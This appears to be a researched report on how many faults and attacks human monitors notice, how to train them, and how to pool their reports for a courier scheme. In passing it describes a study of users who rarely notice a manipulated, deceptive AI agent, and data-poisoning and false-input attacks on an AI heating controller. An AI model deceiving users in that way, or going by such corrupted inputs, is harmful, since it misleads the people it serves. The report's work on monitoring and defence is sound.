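The researchers used participants' comments to identify six ways people missed attacks. Some concentrated so hard on finishing the task that they had no attention left for anything else. Some checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Others accepted the risk because the agent was useful, took a warning as a sign of a safe system, assumed that an agent that worked well must also be secure, or checked less as good results accumulated. The researchers think these habits build on one another until people hardly check at all, but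 they based this sequence on comments from a session of about 40 minutes and didn't follow anyone over time.

People who had heard of or experienced problems with AI systems, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for everyone else. This looks like the opposite of the result for the drivers. Perhaps people who lose a satellite signal learn to wait, because it usually comes back by itself, while people who get a wrong answer from an AI system learn to check the next one, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

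Li and colleagues also present their platform as a training tool, a "security flight simulator" in which people can experience an attack safely. Over 90% of the participants who had noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. But these participants had already done better than most, and they stated this intention minutes after the experience. The researchers didn't test them on another attack, so the result doesn't show that the experience made anyone better at noticing attacks.

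### Drone operators with a camera to check

Detecting attacks was part of the drone operators' job. In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) used the fact that many drones carry a camera whose picture doesn't depend on the satellite signal. If the map shows the drone over the coast and the camera shows a grid of streets, the position on the map is false.

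Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 completed a tutorial and an 18-minute practice session. They then ran two more 18-minute sessions in a simulator, one with three drones and one with six. They had to steer the drones away from hazards and count road junctions in the camera picture. Over the two sessions, each person also received 15 alerts that a drone might be under attack, 7 of them false. For each alert, they decided whether to take control of the drone and send it home.

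Operators recognised 78% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 84% of the false alerts. They had no training in detecting attacks beyond the tutorial and practice. Managing six drones instead of three led to more damage from hazards but didn't measurably reduce the share of correct decisions about attacks. Operators did better the more often they played video games. Operators who took longer over their checks got fewer right, perhaps because the difficult cases took longer.

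These figures apply only after an alert has appeared. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left open whether operators would have noticed an attack without an alert. The attacks were also fairly abrupt, since each turned the drone at least 30 degrees off course. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (2019) that an attacker can stay hidden by adding small deviations gradually.

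When about half the alerts were real, operators who decided that a drone was under attack were right about 85% of the time. As with the couriers' reports, that share depends on how common real attacks are, and would fall to about 20% if only one alert in 20 were real.

Operators' accuracy depended somewhat on what they compared. Across 641 location checks, Elfar and colleagues found errors in 15.0% of checks based on road patterns, 19.3% of those based on landmarks and 20.4% of those based on changes in terrain. Both papers report 36 participants and nearly identical results for these cues, so they seem to describe the same sessions and shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) identified two main checking strategies and found no significant difference in how often they led to correct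 detection.

Elfar and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar pairs of places looked, and used the ratings to predict where an operator would judge a drone's position correctly. The system could then request a check when the drone was over distinctive ground. A delivery company could likewise ask a courier to confirm her position at an unusual junction, where a false location would be obvious, rather than halfway along a street that looks like all the others.

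### Choosing a starting figure

The experiments differ in how much warning people had, what they could check the system against, and how much effort that took.

| | Drivers | AI-agent users | Drone operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | A general notice, a reminder beside each reply, or an alert | An alert for each possible attack, about half of them false |
| Independent reference | Street signs, road types, landmarks | Varied by task, such as original documents or a price from another source | The drone's camera picture |
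| Cost of checking | Reading signs while driving | From rereading a letter to checking travel prices | Comparing the camera with the map while managing several drones |
| Attacks noticed | 5% of people, over up to four drives | 8.6%, 20.0% or 25.0% of cases, depending on the warning | 78% of real attacks |
| False-alarm rate | Not measured | Not measured | 16% of false alerts |

The alerts shouldn't be credited with the whole difference between 5% and 78%, because the drone operators also knew what kind of attack to expect and had a picture on the same screen to check against. The AI-agent experiment is a better guide to the effect of a warning alone, because people did the same tasks with different warnings. In that experiment, an alert raised the rate only to 25.0%. The drivers always had a good reference outside the window but no reason to consult it. People who got an alert while choosing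 transport had a reason to check, but checking was hard work, and most missed the false price.

A monitor in an organised scheme falls somewhere between these groups. She knows that faults are possible and that someone wants to hear about them, but she gets no warning when one occurs. None of these experiments tested exactly that situation. The closest group saw a reminder beside each reply and noticed something in 20.0% of cases, a figure that includes people who were merely unsure.

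For a carefully hidden attack, an organiser could reasonably start by assuming each monitor has a 5% chance of noticing it, and treat 20% as optimistic. She should also check whether the scheme would still be worth running at 1%, which is near the bottom of the drivers' confidence interval and close to their rate per drive. If her system can raise an alert and give monitors something easy to compare, 25% is a safer starting point than 78% until she has tested it with her own monitors.

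Real monitors could do better or worse than any of these figures. The researchers designed the attacks on drivers and AI users to be hard to see, so a clumsier attack or an ordinary software error may be easier to notice. Couriers also know their work better than volunteers know a simulator. But each experiment lasted an hour or two at most, and a courier would have to stay attentive through months when nothing goes wrong. The organiser could use seeded faults to replace the borrowed figure with one from her own system, provided the faults are about as hard to see as the attacks that worry her.

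## Training monitors to recognise unexpected behaviour

Organisers train monitors in the hope of raising their chance of noticing an attack above 5% or 20%. The most relevant test is the home-heating study by Vasalou and colleagues, in which ten households in England learned to use an AI-controlled radiator and then each faced six simulated attacks over four weeks. They noticed 47 of the 60 attacks, or 78%. An ordinary scheme should expect a lower rate, but the study shows fairly clearly which parts of the training worked.

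### The radiator and the two training sessions

The heating controller, called Squid, ran one radiator in a room the household used often. It worked with energy prices that changed every half hour. Each time someone set a temperature, Squid recorded it with the price at that moment and fitted a straight line to the records:

target temperature = temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price

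Suppose a household's line starts at 24°C and falls by 0.2°C for every penny that a unit of energy costs. Squid would aim for 22°C at 10p and 18°C at 30p. An attacker could make the room cold by corrupting the line or by giving Squid a false price.

The researchers visited each home to install the equipment and spent 30 minutes teaching the household about changing prices, the algorithm, and the app's charts and log. They followed this with four one-minute videos and a 15-minute online conversation each week. Nine households used Squid for three weeks before the attacks began, and the tenth for two.

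The second session, also 30 minutes, covered attacks. The researchers attacked the controller in front of the participants, who learned to listen for a buzzing valve, feel for a cold room and check a gauge that turned red when the price sensitivity was abnormal. The participants found the affected heating profile in the log, reset it and re-entered their preferred temperature. They also practised finding an attack that had happened while they were out. The researchers demonstrated only one kind of attack but told participants that others could look different.

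Participants also got a diagnostic tool on their phones. They answered four or five questions about what Squid was doing, with pictures showing where to look, and the tool then displayed a verdict. If the answers pointed to an attack, a one-minute video explained the type of attack and how to respond to it. The researchers kept the tool separate from Squid because someone who had taken control of Squid could have altered any instructions inside it.

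### What the households noticed

Each household faced three kinds of attack, twice each. Two were poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a model learns from. In the open version, the researchers entered false temperatures of 7.5 to 10°C twice a minute for 20 minutes. In the hidden version, they entered low temperatures over an hour and deleted the records. Both kept the room cold until someone reset the profile. In the price attack, they gave the model false prices for five hours but did not corrupt what it had learned. The right response was to switch Squid to manual until the attack ended.

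| Attack | Signs | Noticed | Diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open poisoning (demonstrated in training) | Many extra log entries, low temperatures, red gauge, buzzing valve, cold room | 20 of 20 | 90% |
| Hidden poisoning | Low temperatures in the log, red gauge, buzzing valve, cold room | 19 of 20 | 45% |
| False prices | High prices and low temperatures in the log, a peak in one chart, cold room for up to five hours | 8 of 20 | 10% |

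Five households noticed the false prices, three of them both times. The paper reports 48 correct diagnoses, although these counts add up to 47, and in one passage it puts the number of households that noticed at four.

The diagnosis percentages seem to count missed attacks as wrong. If so, households correctly diagnosed 18, 9 and 2 of the 20 attacks of each kind. They identified false prices as the cause in only two of the eight cases where they noticed the effect, and the paper reports that none of them took the right action. This is good evidence for asking monitors to report anomalies and leaving the diagnosis to someone else.

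Half the households also raised one or two false alarms, eight in all. Each time, the diagnostic tool helped them establish that there was no attack. If the attacks fell on 60 of the 280 household-days, the false-alarm rate was about 8 in 220 attack-free household-days, or 4% a day. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one attack a year, about 6% of a household's reports would be right.

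### Why the training carried over to only one new attack

The hidden poisoning differed from the demonstrated attack mainly in the log. The gauge still turned red, the room still stayed cold, and the same reset fixed it. Participants could repeat what they had practised without realising they faced a different attack, and most couldn't tell the two apart afterwards. Their success shows that the training still worked when one sign was missing, which is a fairly mild test.

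The price attack left the gauge in its normal position, so the quick check that many people relied on didn't reveal it. Its effect ended after five hours, so a household that was out might never have felt it. To recognise the attack in the log, participants needed to know what a normal price looked like, but 12 of the 18 looked only for odd temperatures. One participant, who didn't pay the heating bill, thought he would recognise a wrong price because it wouldn't be "£1 or £100". Squid used historical prices from 2019, so nobody could have checked them against that day's tariff.

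Squid was supposed to lower the temperature when energy became expensive, so the false prices also provided an innocent explanation for the cold. Three participants who saw a high price beside a low temperature concluded that Squid was working as intended. The study can't separate the effects of the missing gauge signal, the short duration and the unfamiliar prices, since they all occurred together.

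The diagnostic tool was supposed to teach people to distinguish the attacks, but participants got used to it and clicked through the questions. Their answers usually led to a diagnosis of the demonstrated attack and an instruction to reset the profile. Nobody told them when this was wrong, so each mistake seemed to confirm that all attacks were alike. Most watched the explanatory video only once. In a third of the attacks, households reset the profile before opening the tool, sometimes because they were making dinner, had a deadline or felt ill.

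Resetting Squid erased the preferences that the household had spent weeks teaching it, and eight households didn't consistently teach it again. They then had to judge a default model whose behaviour they hardly knew. One couple kept setting the room to 18°C and couldn't explain why Squid lowered it to about 15°C. This kind of confusion caused some false alarms, and valves that buzzed because of ordinary hardware problems caused others. Three participants had normal settings that already put the gauge in the red, so a red reading was less useful as a warning in their homes than in others.

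### Why ordinary monitors would notice less

Participants knew that attacks were coming and could earn £10 for each one they diagnosed, up to £60. The researchers spoke to them every week and usually timed the attacks for when participants expected to be at home. All but one participant had a degree, and the researchers recruited nine of the ten households through their extended networks. Eight households had two adults, so one person could notice what the other had missed. The 78% is therefore a rate for households, and a courier riding alone has no second person to notice what they miss.

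There was also no untrained control group, so nobody can say how much of the 78% was due to the training. Households without training might have noticed many of the poisoning attacks, because a cold room is hard to ignore.

Participants' attention changed within four weeks, even with money on offer. Fifteen began by checking the app regularly, often every day. Five of them later stopped searching and waited until they felt the cold or heard the valve. One said of the last attacks that she "forgot about it and realised the room was cold". Psychologists use the term "vigilance decline" for a fall in detection over a long watch. The interviews show that habits changed, but they don't prove that these participants missed more attacks.

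### What large trials of phishing training found

Trials of training against phishing, emails that try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, have control groups. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training. When employees clicked a link, those in the training groups saw a lesson about phishing and those in the control group saw an ordinary error page.

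Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, or roughly 12% of the time instead of 14%. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. Employees who had just completed the organisation's required yearly security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

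The effect was small partly because few people got much training. In a typical month, only about a tenth of employees clicked and so saw a lesson. More than half of the lessons lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all lessons. Those who completed an interactive lesson, with questions to answer, were about 19% less likely to click later than those who left it unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, although employees who completed a static page of advice showed no such benefit.

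Other trials are hardly more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, which found no benefit from lessons of this kind and some sign of harm. In a later, smaller study by the same group, training worked no better than emails warning of the consequences of failing another test. This suggests the reminder helped more than the lesson did. People may also quickly forget what they learn. In several studies, scores on security quizzes returned to their original level within four or five months, and in one the gain had disappeared after a month.

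These results apply only partly to monitoring. An employee can pass a phishing test by deleting the suspicious email, but a monitor also needs to report what she notices. The trial didn't measure reporting, which can warn a whole organisation. The lessons were also much less substantial than an hour of teaching at home with a live attack. So the trials don't show that hands-on training fails, but they do give an organiser good reason to measure what her monitors notice rather than rely on completed courses or on promises to be more careful, such as those people made after noticing a deceptive AI agent.

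### When faults are rare

Even well-trained monitors may become less likely to report a fault if they rarely see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching for something in a picture become much less accurate when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their experiments missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in 100 did. The difference was even larger in a game where players searched for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

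People might miss rare targets because they see less well or because they want more evidence before saying that they have seen something. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person tells targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) is how much convincing she needs before she reports one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication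 bias. Professional searchers, such as radiologists, didn't reliably differ from novices.

A courier who has met no faults for months may therefore still be able to recognise one, but be less willing to call it a fault. The comparison is loose because people in these experiments were searching a picture and had to answer each time, while a courier is trying to deliver food. Older vigilance experiments used signals that came and went, which are more like an odd instruction from an app. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that these experiments also suggest people find signals less often when they are rare.

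Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A delivery company should therefore probably not message couriers after every uneventful workday to confirm that the system worked.

Researchers have had trouble finding ways to stop people missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although target frequency had a stronger effect. The £10 payments in the heating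 study may have helped in a similar way.

A more practical method is to scatter extra targets through the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students looking for letters on a screen. In one experiment with 81 students, the extra targets raised the hit rate for the ordinary ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. But when students searched for two different letters and the extra targets were all the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter.

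Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found a fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

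### A training sequence for couriers

The evidence supports training monitors in five steps. Monitors learn how the system normally behaves, see a live fault, practise a short check, practise on cases that look like faults but aren't, and are then tested with deliberately inserted faults. Nobody has tested the five steps together, so the final step should also be used to check whether the earlier ones work.

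New couriers could spend their first two or three weeks learning the usual routes. On one job per shift, a courier chooses her own route before looking at the app's, then compares the two and tries to find out why they differ, if they do. She will learn that the trip from the station to the hospital usually takes 9 to 13 minutes, that the app avoids the market on Saturdays, and that it sometimes combines two orders. Someone who has worked the district for years may need only a day of this. Everyone should repeat it after a major update or a change of district, because the households lost their sense of what was normal after resetting their controllers.

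The trainer then shows a fault as it happens. She can feed a false location to a training phone on a quiet street while the couriers watch the position jump and the app carry on with plausible instructions. She should then show a fault that looks different, such as a map that marks an open bridge as closed. The households in the heating study saw only one attack and went on to treat every attack as if it were that one. Showing two or three faults is a sensible response, although the study didn't test it.

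Next, the couriers practise a check they can do in less than a minute with the bicycle stopped. They should carry the questions on a card, since an attacker who controls the app could change anything it displays.

1. Does the street sign show a different name from the map?
2. Is the route much longer than the usual one?
3. Is the app's reason for the route, such as a closed bridge, false or impossible to confirm?
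4. Did the signal drop or the position jump shortly before?

A courier reports the route if the answer to the first question is yes, or if at least two of the other answers are yes. This rule is a starting point, and the organiser can loosen or tighten it once she has some results.

The courier also needs something safe to do straight away. Vasalou and colleagues suggest that pausing the system is better than resetting it, because a pause stops the harm and gives the user time to think. A courier could take a screenshot, send the report and ride the way she knows, and the company has to allow this without a penalty. She shouldn't reinstall the app first, because that could destroy evidence an investigator needs, just as resetting Squid removed the false entries along with the problem.

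Couriers then work through about ten short cases, some with faults and some without. The cases without faults might include a real road closure, a weak signal between tall buildings, two combined orders and a new rule that keeps bicycles out of a pedestrian zone. Practising on these should reduce false alarms, but it could also teach couriers to find an innocent explanation for everything. They should therefore accept such an explanation only if something other than the app supports it. In the heating study, the high price that seemed to explain the cold room was part of the attack. If the app shows a bridge as closed, couriers can look for a barrier or ask another rider.

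All this fits into two or three short sessions. The company should hold them in person and during paid hours, because few employees finished a lesson they could close. A refresher every few months is a reasonable guess until the company has its own measurements.

### Measuring the result with seeded faults

A seeded fault for couriers could be a detour of a few hundred metres on safe roads. The company pays for the extra time and leaves the delay out of any performance score. It tells couriers in advance that such detours will happen, but not when. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew about the phishing simulations in the same way, and the organisation assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs. One person keeps a record of all seeded faults and can switch any of them off at once. Reports that don't match a recorded fault go to an investigator as usual.

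To test whether the training works, the organiser can train a randomly chosen half of the couriers first, then send both halves the same seeded faults. Comparing the same couriers before and after training would be much less reliable, because one detour may be far easier to notice than another. Some phishing emails, similarly, fooled many more people than others. If couriers truly notice 5% of seeded faults without training and 20% with it, a test with one fault per courier needs about 76 couriers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller company can send each courier several faults, but repeated results from one person add less information than results from new people.

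The organiser should count false alarms as well. Suppose untrained couriers report 10% of seeded faults and raise a false alarm on 1% of clean shifts, while trained couriers report 25% and raise a false alarm on 4.3%. d′ is about 1.04 for both groups, so the training has made couriers more willing to report but no better at telling faults from ordinary detours. That may still be useful if investigating reports takes little time or money. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, d′ would have risen to about 1.65, which would mean the couriers had learned to recognise faults.

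Some of the seeded faults should be of a kind the training didn't cover. If couriers catch the false locations they practised on but miss a diverted order, the organiser has the same problem as with the false energy prices, and she shouldn't use the hit rate for one kind of fault to estimate the hit rate for the other.

A hit rate measured while many faults are seeded may also be too high for a period without seeding, because extra targets helped the students mainly by making targets seem more common. The students saw extra targets in between a sixth and a quarter of all their searches, far more often than couriers could see seeded faults. Seeding one harmless detour a month may therefore do little to keep couriers alert, though it can still be used to test whether they are.

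The organiser should therefore continue at a low, steady rate and compare the hit rate just after training with the rates three and six months later. Plans should use the later figures, because an attack is more likely to come in an ordinary month than in the week after a training session.

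## Choosing the number of monitors and the threshold for investigating

A single courier with a 5% chance of reporting a false location is a poor detector. Fifty couriers who all meet the same fault may do much better, because only one of them has to report it. To calculate their chance, start with the misses. If p is each courier's hit rate, she misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the couriers notice and report independently of one another, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reports it is therefore

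pooled detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the 5% from the driving experiment and 50 couriers, everyone misses the fault with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so pooled detection is 92%. The organiser can also turn the formula around to find out how many couriers she needs, using natural logarithms:

n = ln(1 − target) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Catching 90% of faults requires 11 couriers if each courier's hit rate is 20%, 45 if it is 5%, and 230 if it is 1%. At 1%, 50 couriers would catch only 39% of faults.

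### When everyone misses the same fault

Couriers who ride the same streets with the same app are unlikely to miss faults independently. Suppose that half of all faults are invisible to every courier, and that each courier reports any of the others with probability 0.10. Her average hit rate is still 0.05, but pooled detection for 50 couriers is now

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) = 0.497

or about 50%. Recruiting more couriers barely helps, because the 50 already catch nearly everything that a courier can see.

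| Couriers | Same 5% chance for every fault | Half the faults invisible, 10% chance for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Counting the reports for each seeded fault can reveal this problem, which doesn't show up in the average hit rate. If each courier independently had a 5% chance of reporting each fault, 50 couriers would send between one and five reports for nearly nine faults in ten, and none for about one in 13. If half the seeded faults get no reports and the other half get about five each, the couriers share a blind spot.

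Software engineers face a similar problem when they combine several ways of finding errors in a program. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) builds on earlier work on programs that separate teams write for the same task. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs can't be expected to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for all of them. The paper shows that many results from this earlier work also hold for methods of finding faults. But the earlier work also found that programs made different on purpose can do even better together than if they failed independently.

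The same can happen with monitors. Suppose couriers can see only half the faults and restaurant staff can see only the others, and each person has a 10% chance of reporting a fault they can see. Fifty couriers would catch about 50% of all faults. Twenty-five couriers and 25 restaurant workers would catch 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, slightly more than the 92% for 50 independent monitors.

An organiser who already has 50 daytime couriers in the centre should therefore look for people in other positions before recruiting more of them. Evening couriers may meet a fault that affects only late orders, and suburban couriers ride on streets the others never use. Restaurant staff and customers see screens that couriers don't. Someone who uses the app in Polish might be the only person to notice that a translated instruction sends riders the wrong way. The gain will usually be smaller than in the example,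 because real groups see many of the same faults. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that diversity makes software systems more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

### How many reports before someone investigates

More monitors also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of 50 couriers has a 2% chance of raising one in any week, and that a fault occurs in one week in 50. In a clean week, the chance of at least one report is

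1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.636

In a fault week, a courier stays silent only if she misses the fault and raises no false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The chance of at least one report is then

1 − 0.931⁵⁰ = 0.972

If the company investigates after any single report, it does so in 97% of fault weeks. But clean weeks are 49 times as common, so the share of investigations that fall in a fault week is only

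(0.02 × 0.972) ÷ (0.02 × 0.972 + 0.98 × 0.636) = 0.030

Waiting for four reports changes the balance. A courier reports something with probability 0.069 in a fault week and 0.02 in a clean one, and the chance of exactly k reports from 50 couriers follows the binomial formula. In a fault week, the chances of zero, one, two and three reports are 0.0280, 0.1038, 0.1885 and 0.2236. They add up to about 0.544, which leaves 0.456 for four or more. In a clean week the same four chances are 0.3642, 0.3716, 0.1858 and 0.0607, which leaves about 0.018. The share of real alarms rises to

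(0.02 × 0.456) ÷ (0.02 × 0.456 + 0.98 × 0.018) = 0.34

| Reports needed in a week | Fault weeks caught | Clean weeks with an alarm | Alarms that are real | Investigations per 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 64% | 3% | 32 |
| 2 | 87% | 26% | 6% | 14 |
| 3 | 68% | 8% | 15% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 46% | 2% | 34% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.3% | 62% | 0.4 |

The 97% in the first row slightly overstates detection. It is higher than the 92% from the pooled-detection formula because it includes weeks when the only report was a false alarm about something else. In those weeks, an investigator would find the real fault only by chance while looking into the false alarm.

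The 2% is also invented, and real monitors may raise more false alarms. Each household in the heating study raised roughly one every four weeks. If couriers did the same, 50 of them would send about 12 false reports a week, and a threshold of four would be useless.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows where such a threshold should lie. For a large group to have fewer false alarms and fewer misses than one person, the share of members who must raise the alarm has to be higher than the individual false-alarm rate and lower than the individual hit rate. In the example, that means between 2% and 6.9% of the 50 couriers, or between one report and about three and a half. A threshold of four reports is above that range, so it misses more than half of the faults. A majority vote would fail, since 26 couriers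 will almost never report in the same week.

A larger group makes choosing a threshold much easier. With 500 independent couriers who all encounter the fault, a threshold of 20 reports (4%) would catch more than 99% of faults, and about 87% of alarms would be real. Marshall and colleagues show that the best threshold within the range depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does.

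The company can count reports as they arrive instead of waiting for the end of the week. *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* (2010) analyses a centre that decides as soon as the votes for one answer reach a set number. A dispatch office can likewise start investigating when the third report arrives. It should still drop old reports from the count, because over a long enough period false alarms alone will reach any threshold.

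### Severity and detail

A fixed threshold treats a detour through a park the same as a route onto a motorway. To take severity into account, the organiser can estimate the chance of a fault and investigate whenever

chance of a fault × harm avoided > cost of investigating

In the example, each courier who reports instead of staying silent multiplies the odds of a fault by about 3.6 ((0.069 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.931 ÷ 0.98)). The chance that a fault is present is about 0.6% after exactly one report in a week, 2% after two, 7% after three, 21% after four and 50% after five. One report leaves the chance below the organiser's starting estimate of 2%, because 50 couriers send an average of one false report in a week without a fault and three or four reports in a week with one.

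If an investigation costs €200, it is worth doing after four reports if finding the fault would avoid at least €930 of harm, but after a single report only if it would avoid more than about €35,000. A route that directs cyclists onto a motorway could kill someone, so the company should act on the first report. It can wait for more reports if the fault is a wrong estimate of the arrival time.

The first response can also take little effort, such as a dispatcher spending five minutes checking a route or warning the other couriers. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on phishing warnings that draw on other people's reports. The warnings' accuracy rate influenced people more than the number of reports or who had sent them, and it improved their detection and reduced false positives. A company that warns couriers early should therefore tell them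 how often such warnings have been right. After a warning, though, further reports are no longer independent and shouldn't count towards the threshold in the same way.

A company can require fewer reports before investigating if the reports are detailed enough to match with one another. Suppose false alarms are spread evenly over ten districts, while a real fault affects one district that all 50 couriers ride through. If the company requires two reports about the same district, it catches about 74% of faults and about 25% of its alarms are real, compared with 68% and 15% if it requires three reports about anything. Asking couriers for the place, the time and a screenshot takes them a few seconds and makes this matching possible.

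Many people can report the same false alarm. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) describes a mid-December peak in reports caused by one genuine email, which told staff that their passwords had expired and gave them 60 minutes to change them. No threshold would have filtered out that alarm, because the email looked suspicious to everyone for the same reason. The researchers treated reports as duplicates if the emails had the same title and arrived within two days of each other. A courier scheme could group reports by street and hour, so that an investigator checks a real road closure only once, however many people report it.

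Couriers also talk to each other, so one worried message in a group chat can produce five reports that together provide little more evidence than one. *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (2026) describes the same problem in a mathematical model of groups that flee from danger. As a group in the model grows, it can keep its false-alarm rate steady only by raising the threshold or giving less weight to other members' alarms. The reporting form could ask whether the courier noticed the problem before hearing about it from someone else.

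### Track records, newcomers and minorities

Some people's reports deserve more weight than others'. If a careful courier notices 10% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of weeks, her report multiplies the odds of a fault by about 23. An ordinary courier's report multiplies them by 3.6, so hers is worth about two and a half ordinary reports.

Heartfield, Loukas and Gan (2017), in *An eye for deception*, built a reporting program that estimates how reliable each report is from a profile of its sender, including how well the sender knows the platform, how often and how long they use it, and how recently they had security training. Reports that score above a set threshold can trigger an automatic response or go to a person for review. The researchers tried the program with seven participants, far too few to show that such scores work in general.

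In *Don't Forget the Human*, Burda, Allodi and Zannone propose concentrating on "phishing champions", employees who are particularly good at spotting attacks. They had sent staff at their university a fake request to register holiday hours through a procedure that the university didn't use. Junior researchers fell for it fastest and most often, while senior and support staff, who presumably knew the real procedures better, fell for it much less often. Twenty-three employees reported the email, many of them while the campaign was at its peak. Burda and colleagues estimate that blocking it after the first few reports could have cut the number of victims by 25 to 40%. They leave open how many reports should trigger the block and how much weight to give each champion.

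Most people report too rarely to build up a track record. In *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, Burda, Allodi and colleagues counted 8,369 emails that 1,460 university employees reported over 766 days. Half of these employees reported no more than two. Someone whose only report was wrong has an accuracy of 0%, but a single report is almost no evidence of how reliable that person is.

A simple correction is to start everyone at the group's average. If 20% of all reports turn out to be right, the organiser can credit each courier with ten imaginary reports, two of them right:

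adjusted record = (right reports + 2) ÷ (all reports + 10)

A newcomer whose first report is wrong then has a record of 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, while a courier with 12 right reports out of 20 has 14 ÷ 30, or 47%. The choice of ten is a judgement, and a larger number would make the scores change more slowly.

Profiles like those in Heartfield and colleagues' program would probably put newcomers and part-time workers at a disadvantage before they had reported anything. Newcomers may already be reluctant to report. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, cites evidence that employees with little job experience are less likely to report phishing. If the company also ignores their first reports, they have little reason to send more, and their record never improves. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which public credit combined with rewards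 and punishments best balanced the number of reports with their accuracy. But public penalties could make newcomers more reluctant, because they have the most to lose from them. A courier in her first week, for example, can't yet tell an odd route from a normal one.

Minorities face a different problem, because other monitors may be unable to see the faults they report. If three of the 50 couriers use the app in Polish and its Polish instructions are wrong, the other 47 can't confirm their reports. Scoring couriers by how often they agree with the others would then mark all three as unreliable. They would also be marked as unreliable if an investigator tested the English version, found nothing and closed the case as a false alarm.

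The organiser can limit this harm by using track records only to decide which reports to read first, and by setting a deadline for reading the rest. A report should count as wrong only when an investigator has found an innocent explanation for it, and unresolved cases should not change the monitor's record. The organiser should also check from time to time whether reports from one shift, district or language group are repeatedly read last.

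### Phishing reports at a large company

The best workplace test of pooled detection is *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study of 14,733 randomly chosen employees at a company with more than 56,000 staff. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails at random times and gave them a button for reporting suspicious messages. Participants knew that the company sometimes sent such tests but didn't know about the study.

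Participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, a hit rate of 9.4%. That is higher than the 5% for drivers, but two-thirds of them saw a warning above the emails, so it isn't a rate for unprompted people. People who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the emails they received, compared with 10.2% for those who rarely used one and 7.6% for those who mostly worked with a single program, such as shop staff. Couriers who use one app all day may be more like the shop staff than the office workers.

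Participants differed widely in how likely they were to report an email. Only 29% reported any email, real or simulated, whereas 54% would have reported at least one of their eight emails if everyone had the same 9.4% chance of reporting each one. These differences barely affect the accuracy of the pooled-detection formula when an attack reaches a random mix of employees, but they matter when it reaches only one kind of employee. The formula gives a 99% probability that at least one of 20 office workers would report an email, compared with 79% for 20 shop workers.

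Some emails were also harder to recognise than others. Reports ranged from 832 (5.6% of recipients) for one simulated email to 2,538 (17.2%) for another. Real attacks may vary more, since Burda and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to report believable phishing emails. An organiser should base the number of monitors on the hit rate for a difficult fault.

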